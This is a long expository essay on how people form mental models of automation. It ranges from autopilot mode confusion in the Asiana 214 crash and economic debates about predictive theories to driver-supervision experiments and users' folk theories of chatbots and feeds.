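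Degani and Heymann cite an incident report from NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System in which an autopilot had no altitude at which to stop. A crew climbing to 27,000 feet had passed 26,500 when air traffic control told them to descend to 24,000. The first officer selected 24,000, but the aircraft was already in capture mode and kept climbing at about 300 feet per minute. Neither pilot noticed until a controller asked for their altitude, which was 28,500 feet. In this case the new altitude lay behind both points, so a pilot who applied the manual's rule would have predicted the climb. The crew evidently did not have the rule in mind or did not apply it in time.

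In a much more serious case, Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777 from Seoul, struck a seawall while landing at San Francisco on July 6, 2013. Three passengers died, and 49 other people were seriously injured. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), attributes part of what happened to the pilot's "faulty mental model of the airplane's automation logic".

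The pilot was a trainee captain on the 777, flying under an instructor's supervision. The aircraft was too high, so he selected an autopilot mode called flight level change to descend faster. But the autopilot was set to an altitude above the aircraft, so the aircraft began to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle, which normally adjusts engine power to maintain speed, into a mode called HOLD.

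The autothrottle does not control speed in HOLD mode. Roger Cox, a senior NTSB investigator who worked on the case, explains that its motors disengage and the engines deliver whatever thrust the pilot sets with the levers. Boeing designed it this way so pilots could make a temporary adjustment without disconnecting the autothrottle. The pilot's levers were at idle, so the aircraft kept slowing down. None of the three crew members watching the approach noticed the mode change.

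The pilot expected the aircraft to maintain its speed. In remarks reported by AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, Robert Sumwalt, a board member and former airline pilot, said the pilot had expected the aircraft to do something it was not designed to do, and that his training might have misled him. His expectation was close to the truth. An Informa Markets article, written by someone who took part in concluding the investigation, explains that a fully disconnected 777 autothrottle will "wake up" and add thrust if the aircraft gets too slow, but one that is connected and in HOLD will not. Most people would guess the opposite. The instructor who had taught the captain's ground class did not understand this either.

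For the test, the task divides the aircraft's states into those in which automation controls the speed and those in which the pilot must. Once the autothrottle entered HOLD, the pilot had to control the speed, but his model indicated that automation was doing so. With the autopilot off, turning off both flight directors (displays that guide the pilot's steering) at the same time would have returned the autothrottle to speed mode, and it would have held the approach speed of 137 knots. According to the NTSB's *Operational Factors*, a set of slides from its investigators, the pilots turned off only one. By the time the instructor called out the speed, the aircraft was at 90 feet and 110 knots, too low and too slow to climb away.

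The pilot's false belief was only one of several causes. The NTSB also blamed the crew's poor management of the descent, their failure to monitor the airspeed and their delay in abandoning the landing, and it listed fatigue and weak supervision as contributing factors. Any of the crew could have recovered from the error by checking the airspeed in time, but the false belief gave the pilot less reason to check it.

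Asiana and the NTSB agreed that the automation was hard to understand, but a mismatch between a system and its user's model does not show which one should change. GBH's *NTSB Too Much Technology Too Little Training Caused Asiana Crash* (2014) reports the airline's argument that the autothrottle should have kept maintaining speed after the pilot put it in HOLD. The NTSB said that a simpler design and better training could both reduce errors like his.

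### Why average accuracy is the wrong measure

A pilot who believed that the autothrottle always protects the aircraft's speed would have been right on most flights. But average accuracy weights every prediction equally, and some wrong predictions can do much more harm than others.

Suppose Ann and Ben each use an AI system 1,000 times, and 50 of each person's uses are high-stakes. Ann's model of the system makes 20 wrong predictions, all in high-stakes uses, and Ben's makes 50, all in trivial ones.

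| | Ann's model | Ben's model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions in 1,000 uses | 20 | 50 |
| Average accuracy | 98% | 95% |
| Wrong predictions in the 50 high-stakes uses | 20 | 0 |
| Accuracy in high-stakes uses | 60% | 100% |

Ann has the higher average accuracy, but she is wrong in two out of every five high-stakes cases. If a trivial mistake costs $1 and a high-stakes mistake costs $10,000, her errors cost $200,000 and Ben's cost $50. Ben's model does less harm as long as a high-stakes mistake costs more than two and a half times as much as a trivial one.

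Experience will tend to make the wrong model look better. Suppose Ann and Ben each try out their model on 30 uses picked at random. Ann has about a 55 per cent chance of seeing no mistakes, and Ben about 21 per cent. If they are careful and practise only on trivial uses, Ann will see a perfect record every time. She will then be confident and see less reason than Ben to check the system's work when the stakes are high. A study that scores people's predictions about an assistant as a single percentage can mislead in the same way unless it also reports which predictions were wrong.

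Degani and Heymann's test avoids this problem by ignoring frequency. An error state counts against a model if the machine can reach it, however rarely. Running the test on Ann's model would reveal the fault before she first used the system. Ben's model would pass if his trivial mistakes counted as differences that don't matter for the task.

The test may be too strict for ordinary life, though. People cannot wait for a perfect model before using a heater or a phone, and some error states are so unlikely, or so easy to get out of, that removing them is not worth the trouble. The test does not account for how likely or how harmful each error state is. A reasonable approach would be to use the test to find the error states, then estimate how often each will occur and how much harm it will do. Average accuracy cannot replace either step, because it does not show where the errors are.

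### What the test assumes

The test proves that a model is adequate only if the test's assumptions hold. The machine must be deterministic, so that the same event in the same state always leads to the same next state. Somebody must be able to list the machine's states and the moves between them. The task must divide those states into definite classes. The tester must also be able to write down what the user believes, which is easier when the user model comes from a manual than when a researcher reconstructs it from interviews, as Kempton did.

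Even ordinary machines can be hard to fit to these assumptions. *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, by Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, reviews the wider family of methods that includes the test. Each part an analyst adds to the description multiplies the number of combined states, which can soon exceed a computer's memory. Most of the methods work with separate states. At the time of the review, those that could handle continuous quantities, such as speed or temperature, could manage no more than about six of them. A proof also depends on an accurate description of the machine, because an analyst working from a wrong one may find problems that the real machine does not have and miss some that it does.

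The random draw in a language-model assistant's software usually violates the assumption of determinism, but a tester could work around this by listing every possible outcome of a request and requiring the user model to allow for all of them. The user could then rely on the assistant when all the outcomes fall into the same class, such as when every likely wording of a thank-you note would be acceptable. But when some outcomes are correct and others are not, a user model passes only if it treats any answer as possibly wrong. That model is safe because the user checks every answer, which means the user is not relying on the assistant.

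The requirement to list the states is a greater obstacle. An assistant's next action depends on all the text in its context, so each different text is in effect a different state. If there are 100,000 possible pieces of text, there are 10<sup>50</sup> possible messages only ten pieces long. Degani and Heymann could explore part of an autopilot in a simulator because it moved among a handful of modes. An assistant's developers can test only a tiny fraction of its possible contexts, and they have no marking procedure for finding which untested contexts they can safely merge with the tested ones. Two requests that look alike to the user may lead to answers of different classes, as L1 and L2 led to different gears one shift later.

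Whether an assistant meets the assumption that the task is specified depends on how people use it. If someone uses it only to sort messages into three folders, they have specified the classes exactly. But someone who wants sound advice on a contract may be unable to say which answers would count as sound, so they could not recognise an error state when they reached one.

The test can still be useful for the ordinary software around the language model. For example, the developer of a calendar assistant can write conventional code that blocks every deletion until the user presses a confirmation button. That code has a few states and behaves the same way every time, so a tester can check whether the user can safely rely on the belief that "it always asks first." If the language model's output determines when the assistant asks, no test of this kind can show that the belief will be correct the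 next time, even if it has been correct a thousand times in a row.

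## Whether past success justifies reliance in new conditions

Someone whose calendar assistant has asked before every deletion, a thousand times in a row, has good reason to expect it to ask next time, even if they are quite wrong about why it asks. But to act on this expectation, for example by no longer keeping backups, they need more than the record. The full argument is:

1. The user model has predicted well so far.
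2. Future uses will resemble past ones in the respects that matter.
3. Any remaining errors will be cheap, or the user will notice them in time to prevent harm.
4. It is therefore safe to rely on the model, even if it is wrong about the mechanism.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise.

A good record is often weaker evidence than it looks. A belief that fails in 0.3 per cent of uses still has about a 5 per cent chance of succeeding a thousand times in a row (0.997<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 0.05), and that failure rate may be fine for a calendar with backups but far too high for one without. The calculation also assumes that the user would have noticed a failure, but someone who accepts a summary without reading the original may miss its mistakes. Finally, it assumes that the next use comes from the same mixture of conditions as the earlier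 ones, which is the second premise and the subject of most of the dispute.

### Friedman and the used car

The best-known defence of false but predictive theories comes from economics. Critics of the standard theory of the firm had surveyed businessmen and found that they did not think as the theory assumed. Milton Friedman replied in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953) that such surveys were irrelevant, and that economists should judge a theory by how well it predicts the phenomena it was designed to explain. For example, a botanist might predict where leaves grow by supposing that each leaf seeks sunlight and can move instantly to a brighter position. Leaves cannot do this, but the prediction may still be good. A householder could likewise defend the valve theory of the thermostat by pointing to its predictions.

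An article in Mises Wire, an economics outlet, objects that Friedman wants predictions to be accurate enough but may be unable to say for what purpose. The user of a machine, at least, can answer this, because the task determines which situations the user must be able to tell apart.

The economist Herbert Simon doubted that the theory of the firm had the record Friedman claimed for it. In *Problems of Methodology* (1963), he pointed out that nobody had observed whether firms operate at the point of greatest profit, and that an investigator would be no more able than the firms to work out where that point was. Someone who relies on an assistant for legal advice because they don't know the law is in much the same position, since they cannot tell how often its advice has been right.

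Daniel Hausman, in *Why Look Under the Hood?* (1992), accepts Friedman's aim for the sake of argument but rejects what Friedman infers from it. In his example, a good used car is one that is safe, economical and comfortable to drive. A test drive samples only a small part of how the car will perform, so it isn't the only useful way to judge the car. A mechanic who opens the hood may find a worn part that made no difference on the drive. Hausman says buyers wouldn't need the mechanic if they could test a car's whole future. Since they can't, the mechanic's opinion is worth having, especially when the car breaks down or the buyer wants to use it in new circumstances.

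Hausman concedes to Friedman that the more a buyer knows about a car's performance, the less an inspection adds, so a buyer has less reason to inspect a friend's old Mustang that has run without trouble for seven years. He also concedes that some faults don't matter for the buyer's intended use, such as a broken air conditioner in Alaska. Hausman asks only whether a theory's assumptions are close enough to the truth for the purpose at hand.

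Friedman nearly conceded the main point in a passage Hausman quotes. He wrote that success with one class of phenomena gives us more confidence about another, and that how much more depends on "how closely related we judge the two classes of phenomena to be". That judgement is the second premise, and we cannot get it from the record of past success. Someone who has driven a car only in summer needs some idea of what cold does to batteries and oil before they can say whether winter driving is closely related to summer driving.

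Simon proposed that conclusions drawn from a theory will be approximately correct if real conditions are close enough to the theory's assumptions. This "principle of continuity of approximation" would help with this judgement where small differences have small effects. For example, a house that leaks slightly more heat than its owner thinks will need slightly more fuel. But the principle is much less useful for machines that switch between modes, like the autothrottle on the Asiana flight, because a machine can behave very differently in two modes that seem alike.

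Examining how two models work can reveal differences between them before those differences cause trouble. *Economic Methodology Meets Interpretable Machine Learning*, a blog post by bcmullins (2020), applies Hausman's argument to statistical models. A polynomial (a formula built from powers of the inputs) and a set of branching yes-or-no rules may fit the same data about equally well. Far outside the range of that data, the polynomial can give absurdly large values, while the rules will keep giving values like those they gave before. An analyst who knows which kind of model they have can anticipate this before seeing a bad prediction.

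A defender of Friedman can reply that the value of an inspection depends on the mechanic's skill. Someone who half understands engines may reject a sound car or, worse, take an unsound one on a long trip because the engine looked clean.

### Medicine without mechanisms

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors often know a treatment works without knowing why, and that their theories of why are frequently less reliable than the results of testing it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain.

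Plausible theories have led doctors and researchers to harm people. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return. It took a series of clinical trials to show they were wrong. In another trial, researchers gave people at high risk of lung cancer large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. They stopped the trial early because the people taking the supplements had more cancer and more deaths than the control group.

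London argued that hospitals should not reject accurate diagnostic software whose workings nobody can follow in favour of less accurate software that doctors can understand. He called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an essay in the Hastings Center Report, falls between the two positions. It argues that explanations which only approximate a program's reasoning can still improve doctors' functional understanding of the program and the accuracy of the decisions they make with it.

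London's case is strong, but the people he defends have much better evidence than most users. In a randomised trial, researchers give a treatment to patients chosen at random and withhold it from the rest, so a good trial shows that the treatment causes the improvement, even if nobody knows how. A person who has simply noticed that an assistant seems to do better on Monday mornings has no such evidence. London also wants hospitals to use each program only for the specific decisions on which researchers have tested it, which concedes much of what Hausman wanted. But he notes that doctors routinely have to apply trial results more widely, because their patients differ in age, sex and other illnesses from the people in the trials.

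One of London's examples shows how easily a change of use can go wrong. A program trained on hospital records predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The prediction was correct because hospitals usually sent asthmatics straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment kept more of them alive. London argues that the program was not biased if its task was to predict deaths under standard care. But if a hospital used it to decide who needed intensive care, the program would rate asthmatics as low-risk, the hospital would send them to an ordinary ward, and more of them would die. The program's past accuracy would no longer justify relying on it, because that accuracy depended on asthmatics getting intensive care.

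### The Lucas critique

Economists know a general form of this problem as the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who set it out in 1976. Governments were using equations fitted to past data to predict the effects of new policies. Lucas objected that the data depended on what people expected the government to do, so a new policy could change the relationships in the equations.

The standard example is inflation and unemployment. In some countries, unemployment tended to be lower in years with higher inflation, and a government might have concluded that it could reduce unemployment permanently by accepting more inflation. But if the pattern held only while inflation took workers and firms by surprise, the policy would break it, because people would come to expect the higher inflation and build it into wages and prices. Unemployment would then rise again.

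Lucas accepted that such equations could still forecast well in the short run if policy did not change. He proposed building models from things that policy does not affect, such as people's preferences and the available technology. Friedman's defenders can fairly reply that a model of people's preferences may also be false, and that economists can find out only by comparing its predictions with events. How much a policy change disturbs a given pattern is also an empirical question, and sometimes the effect is very small.

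When users start to rely on a pattern in a system's behavior, they can change the conditions that produced it. Suppose a manager tries an assistant on short reports, reads every draft and rewords any request that goes badly. After six months of good results, she decides that the assistant is reliable, gives it long reports and stops reading the drafts. She got those results on short reports that she checked herself, and she has now changed both conditions. She could have kept the conditions the same by keeping her old habits, but then she would have saved less time.

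### A theorem about agents that cope with change

These arguments suggest that coping with new conditions requires some causal knowledge. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a precise version of this claim. Its theorem concerns any agent that makes decisions, including software and doctors.

In their setting, the agent makes a decision *D* and receives a utility *U*, a number measuring how good the outcome is. The environment is a set of variables *C* connected by a causal model *M*. The model consists of a graph showing which variables directly affect which others and the probabilities *P* of each variable's values given its direct causes. The agent observes some of these variables and follows a policy π, a rule for choosing *D* from what it observes. Its regret is the expected utility it loses by not following the best policy.

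The environment can change through local interventions. A local intervention alters one variable by a fixed rule that ignores the others, such as forcing it to take a certain value or adding 2 to it. The symbol σ stands for one such change or a random mixture of several, and Σ for the set of all of them. The agent knows which change has occurred but cannot practise in the changed environment. The theorem has three main conditions:

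| Condition in words | In symbols |
|---|---|
| The decision affects the utility directly, without first changing some other part of the environment that affects it. | Desc(*D*) ∩ Anc(*U*) = ∅, where Desc means everything downstream of *D* and Anc everything upstream of *U* |
| The environment matters, so that some change in its probabilities changes the best policy. | For some *P* and *P*′ over *C*, π<sup>best</sup> under *P* ≠ π<sup>best</sup> under *P*′ |
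| After every change in Σ, the agent's regret is at most δ. | E[*U*; π<sub>σ</sub>] ≥ E[*U*; π<sub>σ</sub><sup>best</sup>] − δ for all σ in Σ |

If these conditions hold, someone who knows only the utility function and the agent's policies can work out an approximate causal model of the environment. For each variable *v* with direct causes *pa*, the recovered probability *P*′ differs from the true one by no more than a limit that depends on the regret:

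|*P*′(*v* | *pa*) − *P*(*v* | *pa*)| ≤ γ(δ)

The limit γ(δ) is zero when the regret is zero, and for small regrets it grows in proportion to δ. An agent that always chooses perfectly must therefore have learned the exact causal model of everything that affects its utility, but one that chooses fairly well may have missed some weak causal links. The result holds for "almost all" environments, except where the probabilities happen to balance exactly. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model contains enough information to find policies with low regret.

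Richens and Everitt prove their theorem by finding the points at which the agent's best decision changes. In an example with a person and an AI assistant, the user is the agent and the assistant is part of the environment. This is an interpretation of the theorem, not a claim that they make.

Suppose it costs a user $1 to check an answer and $10 to act on a wrong one. The user should check whenever the chance of a wrong answer is above 10 per cent. With web search on, 4 per cent of the assistant's answers are wrong, so the user should accept them unchecked. An experimenter then announces that she will replace some share of the answers with wrong ones. If that share is 6.25 per cent, the total share of wrong answers is 6.25 + (0.04 × 93.75) = 10 per cent. A user with no regret, meaning one who always chooses the option with the lower expected cost, will start checking at exactly this point,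 so the experimenter can calculate the original 4 per cent from the share of answers she had to replace.

She then switches web search off, and 30 per cent of the assistant's own answers are wrong, so the user should check everything. This time she replaces some answers with correct ones, and the user goes back to accepting them when she replaces two-thirds, which lowers the error rate to 10 per cent. She has learned from the user's choices alone that turning off search raises the assistant's error rate from 4 to 30 per cent.

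The user may never have thought of these numbers, and may even believe that web search works by helping the assistant concentrate. In the theorem's sense they have still learned the causal model, because their choices contain the same information. A false belief about the mechanism can therefore persist through any number of changes in conditions without doing harm, as long as it never affects what the user does. If it does affect a choice, it will lead to a worse result under some change in conditions.

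### How much of the mechanism the user needs to know

The user in this example does not need to know about the language model's parameters, or weights. The weights help cause the answers, so they could be included among the environment variables. The user would then need a model of them to choose well after a change to any single weight, but nobody using an assistant has to deal with changes like that. When a supplier replaces the whole model, the user needs to know how the new version's errors differ from the old one's, and a list of altered weights would not help.

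The user's causal model has to be true of the variables that matter to the decision, such as whether the assistant can search, which documents it has, how hard the question is and which version is running. It can leave out everything below that level, but it must include any common cause of the variables it keeps. Suppose an assistant tends to give short answers to easy questions, so its short answers are usually right and its long ones often wrong. A user notices the pattern and concludes that short answers are reliable, which predicts well for months. Then the supplier sets the assistant to answer everything briefly, and the hard questions get short wrong answers. The user's mistake, which involved no false belief about the weights, was to treat length as a cause of accuracy, or at least as a sign that would stay reliable, when the difficulty of the question affected both.

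This also explains how London can be right about aspirin and Richens and Everitt right about agents. A doctor who knows from trials what a drug does, and for whom, has causal knowledge about the decision to prescribe it. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already had some treatment. To judge those patients' risks without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. Knowing only which symptoms went with which risks on the old ward is not enough.

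The theorem applies less directly to ordinary users because it assumes good decisions after every possible local change to every relevant variable, while most people need to cope with only a few changes. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to have some causal knowledge, but less. So the theorem does not show that a user with a wrong causal model will fail under the conditions they actually meet, or which change would make them fail.

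The first condition also excludes much of what people do with assistants, because wording a request or giving an assistant a job changes what it produces. Deciding whether to check a finished answer meets the condition, since it doesn't change the answer. Richens and Everitt think they could extend the theorem to the excluded cases, because the condition mainly simplifies their proofs. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper with this extension in its title, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*.

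### Drivers who saw the hazard and did not act

A user with a poor causal model might still be safe if the third premise held. They could rely on the machine until something went wrong, notice it and take over. This is how manufacturers expect drivers to supervise cars that steer and brake for themselves.

Victor and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, ran three test-track experiments with 106 drivers, who supervised a highly reliable automated car for 30 minutes. The vehicle in front then moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag that the driver had to respond to. Reminders to supervise kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28 per cent) still crashed while looking at the object. Neither the reminders nor explicit instructions about the system's limitations prevented these crashes.

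With 76 drivers, the true rate under these conditions could plausibly be anywhere from about 19 to 39 per cent. People on a test track may also assume that the organisers would not let them get hurt, so the rate might be lower on a public road. But even a much lower rate would be alarming, because conditions were as favourable to the third premise as they could be. The drivers had been looking in the right direction, and most did avoid the object. Victor and colleagues conclude that those who hit it did not understand that they needed to act. A driver who expects the car to deal with an obstacle can see it and still not notice any error until it is too late.

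People recognise an error by comparing what happens with what they expected, so the third premise depends on the user model. Two smaller experiments support this. In *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (2015), Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues studied how 26 participants reacted when adaptive cruise control failed. This system keeps a car at a set speed and a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. Among participants who already used such systems, reactions were influenced by their mental model but not by their trust in the system. In *Driver Gaze Behaviour* (2019), DeGuzman trained 16 people to recognise the situations in which an automated car would predictably fail. They put their hands on the wheel and took over sooner in those situations than when the car failed unpredictably.

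That seems to be a reason to tell drivers about a system's limitations in advance, but they may not retain what they learn. Beggiato and Krems (2013), in *The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control*, chose 51 participants from 396 applicants and divided them into three matched groups. One group read a realistic description of adaptive cruise control that covered all its potential failures, another read an idealised description that left the failures out, and the third read an incorrect description. The researchers then tracked the participants' mental models and trust in the system over time.

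Experience corrected many of the errors. *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, a thesis on the same subject, reports that even incorrect and incomplete models became more realistic about what the system did. Drivers who had read an idealised description trusted the system more at first, but their trust fell steadily as they met limitations they had not been told about. This supports the first premise, because it means that people do revise a model when the system's behaviour contradicts it.

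But experience also seems to remove true beliefs. Beggiato and Krems found that limitations drivers had heard about but never encountered tended to fade from their mental models. For example, a warning about heavy rain is likely to fade if the driver uses the system for six dry months. The driver has had no occasion to use the warning, but has seen no evidence against it either, because the system's behavior on dry roads isn't evidence of how it behaves in rain.

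A longer record can therefore make the third premise less likely to be true. Each uneventful month adds a little evidence that the system works in familiar conditions, but gives the driver no reason to think about unfamiliar ones. When engineers make the system more reliable, it fails less often, so drivers get less practice in recognising failures. Victor and colleagues conclude that designers should either build automation that does not depend on the driver or make it unmistakable to drivers that the automation depends on them.

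## What users believe about recommendation systems and chatbots

Many of the drivers in these experiments had a description of the automation before they used it. People usually start using a social media feed or a chatbot without one and build a theory of how it works from what they see on the screen and hear from others.

### Folk theories of social media feeds

Researchers began studying these theories with social media, before chatbots were common. A feed's recommendation system is a learned algorithm, meaning that training on data largely determines which posts it shows each user. In *First I "like" it, then I hide it* (2016), Motahhare Eslami and colleagues interviewed 40 Facebook users before, during and after showing them alternative versions of their News Feed. Like Kempton, they identified theories from what people said, and they found ten. Some participants thought Facebook favoured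 the friends they interacted with most, while others thought it favoured whatever was popular with everybody. Participants also made plans based on their theories.

These theories vary in depth. In *Adaptive Folk Theorization as a Path to Algorithmic Literacy on Changing Platforms* (2021), Michael DeVito describes a range from mere awareness that an algorithm is involved to beliefs about parts of how it works. For example, a user might believe that comments count for more than likes without knowing how the system combines the two. Kelley Cotter's *Practical knowledge of algorithms* (2022), a study of left-wing YouTube creators, shows that people can know how to get results from a recommendation system without technical knowledge of it.

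Feed users have little chance to test their theories, because they don't see the posts the system leaves out. Chatbot users can check an answer against another source, but they have more to lose from a wrong theory, since they may act on the answer.

### What people say about chatbots

Most people know what a chatbot does but not how it works. Mishra (2026) analysed an August 2025 survey of 2,301 American adults by the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research in *How do people think AI works?*. When asked what chatbots do, 86 per cent correctly chose writing and answering questions with text. When asked what happens after someone types a question, only 28 per cent chose the best answer, that the system guesses which words should come next. Another 45 per cent thought it looked up the exact answer in a database, 21 per cent thought it followed a script of prewritten responses, and 6 per cent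 thought a human wrote each reply.

Regular users did no better. Among them, 27 per cent chose word-guessing and 44 per cent chose the database, so using a chatbot does not seem to teach people how it works. But the survey may overstate how many people have any theory. The shares for the four answers add up to 100 per cent, and 42 per cent of respondents had never used a chatbot, so many of them were presumably guessing.

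*Into the black box* (Li, Kim and Lou, 2026) used focus groups to study laypeople's theories of chatbots. It found that people build these theories by interpreting terms such as "machine learning", drawing conclusions from their own use and comparing chatbots to familiar objects. Each of these can mislead. For instance, "machine learning" could easily suggest a machine that learns from the person using it.

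The most detailed interviews are with blind users. For *I look at it as the king of knowledge*, Adnin and Das (2024) interviewed 19 people over Zoom between January and March 2024, for 60 to 90 minutes each. Participants shared their screens and showed how they wrote requests and read the answers. The researchers avoided technical terms unless a participant used them first. They asked especially about answers that had surprised people, because a surprise tends to reveal what someone expected.

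Four beliefs come up repeatedly in this research. The table shows how well each predicts the behaviour of a plain chatbot, meaning one without web search, saved memory or a way to run code.

| Belief about the chatbot | What it predicts correctly | What it predicts wrongly | What the error costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is a search engine | Answers on common topics resemble what is on the web, including its mistakes | Every answer comes from a page that exists now | The user accepts outdated or invented answers |
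| It is a store of facts | Widely recorded facts usually come out right | The same question always gets the same answer, and a missing fact gets none | The user takes a fluent guess for a record |
| It predicts words | It can produce fluent falsehoods, and its answers vary | It can do little more than the word suggestions on a phone | The user avoids it for work it does well |
| It learns from corrections | A correction can change later answers in the same conversation | The correction will carry over to new conversations | The user wastes effort, or stops looking for a mistake that will return |

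### The search engine and the store of facts

Most of Adnin and Das's participants thought chatbots pulled information from the internet, but some of them used ChatGPT 3.5, which could not search it. When one of these users, Ruby (all names are pseudonyms), asked about a weight-loss programme, the chatbot advised her to consult her doctor. She concluded that the answer might have come from a medical website. Her inference was reasonable, since a model trained on many medical websites will give the same advice as those sites without visiting them.

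Users who think a chatbot works like a search engine can also keep that belief when it gives wrong answers. Participants thought chatbots were sometimes wrong because they had collected outdated or unverified material from the web. That does happen, but chatbots also invent answers that nobody ever published. A user who thinks every error comes from a bad source will look for bad sources, and may trust an invented answer on a subject where the sources are good.

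Other participants imagined a huge database. "I feel like the information has to sit somewhere," Portia said. Sara thought that if ChatGPT didn't know something, she wouldn't find it anywhere. Two participants knew the term "large language model" but thought it meant the database itself.

The difference between a database and a language model matters most when the fact is missing. A database with no matching record returns nothing, but a language model generates text whether or not its training data contained the fact, so it can produce a wrong answer that looks just like a correct one. A user who thinks the chatbot looks up records will then believe it found one, when it made the answer up.

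Both theories led participants to expect good answers to "factual" and "straightforward" questions. This expectation is often correct for facts that thousands of documents repeat, but it is unreliable for obscure facts, such as the side effects of a rare drug, which users are also unlikely to know already. Someone who tests a chatbot on familiar questions may therefore get many correct answers and then rely on it for a question it is likely to get wrong.

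Mishra argues that the database belief is likely to make people trust chatbots too much. This is plausible, but the survey did not measure whether people who held the belief checked fewer answers. Only 51 per cent of respondents knew that chatbots can make things up. The figure was 49 per cent among users and 52 per cent among non-users. This gap is smaller than the survey's margin of error of 3.2 points, so it is weak evidence that users know less. The figures do suggest that using chatbots had not taught many people about one of their most important faults.

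### The word predictor

Four of Adnin and Das's participants, all of whom had programming experience or partners who worked in technology, thought of chatbots as word-generating machines. Of the four beliefs, this one is the closest to how chatbots work, and it explains why an answer can be fluent and false.

Knowing that a chatbot predicts the next word does not tell the user how good its predictions are. A program that reliably predicts what follows "17 × 24 =" has to produce 408, whatever method it uses. A program that only picks words which often appear together will usually fail at this, but a better word predictor may succeed. The user has to judge the chatbot by comparing it with something else, and the word suggestions on a phone are an obvious choice. The user's conclusion that a chatbot can't solve a problem it has not seen before follows from that comparison, not from the fact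 that it predicts words.

*Six misconceptions about large language models* attributes this error to confusing how developers train a model with what the finished product can do. For example, someone who thinks a chatbot is "just autocomplete" has no reason to expect it to run programs.

The same article discusses the idea that chatbots produce the average of the internet. Adam, one of the word-predictor participants, similarly expected any story from ChatGPT to reuse common themes from classic literature. A default answer may well be bland, but its blandness depends partly on the request and on how the software chooses among the likely next words. A user who thinks blandness is inevitable has no reason to try a different request.

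"Stochastic parrot" is a popular name for a strong version of the word-predictor belief. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models*, the phrase began as shorthand for a broader critique of large models, which included the claim that they stitch together language without reference to meaning. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) notes that people now often apply it to models quite different from those in the original critique. The paper uses tasks resembling invented languages to argue against the view that surface patterns, such as which pieces of text tend to occur together, can ultimately explain everything a model does. Users can predict a chatbot well without settling this dispute, because they need to know which tasks it does reliably, and neither side's description of the mechanism lists them.

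Adnin and Das's interviews suggest that believing a chatbot predicts words also gives users little guidance on how far to trust an answer. One of the four interviewees with this belief, Kevin, saw "clearly no overarching intelligence" in ChatGPT, yet thought its high-level details were right 90 per cent of the time. Adam put the figure at 99.999 per cent, though he probably didn't mean this literally. The other two were more sceptical about accuracy in general, but tended to trust the image descriptions from Be My AI, an app for blind people. Four people are too few to establish a pattern, but their interviews show that someone can know roughly how a chatbot works and still trust it a great deal.

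Technical knowledge can even make predictions worse. Hoefer found that the most cautious users of the TellTime calendar were computer science students. People with less experience of technology were more willing to talk to it as they would to a friend, and so made better use of it. Hoefer used a small convenience sample, but the result makes sense, because the students were probably used to programs that require exact commands, and the calendar didn't require them.

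Knowing that a machine can go wrong seems to help people cope with strange answers. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes research by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro on how people respond to nonsensical output. People with a computer science background or long experience with language models treated it as an error and carried on. Novices thought the model had done it of its own accord, and found it uncanny or frightening.

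### Corrections and memory

Several of the blind users had asked about blindness, received replies that expressed sorrow for them, and typed explanations of why this was inappropriate. One of them, Carla, did so "in the hopes that that would be incorporated in the future". Adnin and Das connect the belief that the chatbot would use such explanations to a fault in the interface. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons for rating an answer had no labels that a screen reader could read out, so many participants didn't know they existed. But they could return to their old conversations, and they assumed that the chatbot would use those conversations too.

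A correction often works at first because it stays in the context for the rest of the conversation, so the chatbot appears to learn. But the same expression of sorrow may come back in a new conversation. Carla put in some unpaid effort and perhaps got another annoying reply. The harm could be greater for someone who corrects a mistake in a drug dose and then assumes that the chatbot will not repeat it.

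Carla's hope had some basis. Companies may reuse logged conversations in later training, so her correction could influence a future model, though she couldn't know whether it would.

People hold different beliefs about how the same chatbot's memory works. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 Chinese users, mostly in their early twenties, about ChatGPT's memory feature, which saves notes from a user's conversations for use in later ones. Some participants were roughly right, saying that the chatbot summarised what they wrote and kept selected points. Others thought that it remembered things only within a single conversation, or that the model was trained further on what they wrote. Many said they didn't know, including one AI researcher who had never used the feature.

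Some users believed that the assistant's memory ends with the conversation, so they started a new chat to reset it when it was stuck on a bad instruction. This works well when memory is off, but when it is on, a stored note could carry the instruction into the new chat, and the user would not know where it came from. The same belief could lead someone to mention an illness in one conversation and be surprised when it affects the advice in another.

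Participants who thought that their chats went straight into the model's training were more worried about privacy. As with Norman's calculator users, this mistaken belief may do some good. A person who therefore keeps a client's name out of a chat also protects the name if the company stores the conversation or somebody steals it.

### Beliefs that have become truer

Whether some of these beliefs are wrong depends on when and where a person uses a chatbot. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Alves and colleagues (2025) listed possible misconceptions from published research and a workshop of about 45 software engineering researchers. They then looked for these in 500 conversations about Python programming from WildChat, a public collection of over a million chats recorded between April 2023 and May 2024. The WildChat chatbot could not search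 the web, run code, accept files or remember earlier conversations, so the team knew which requests it could not fulfil.

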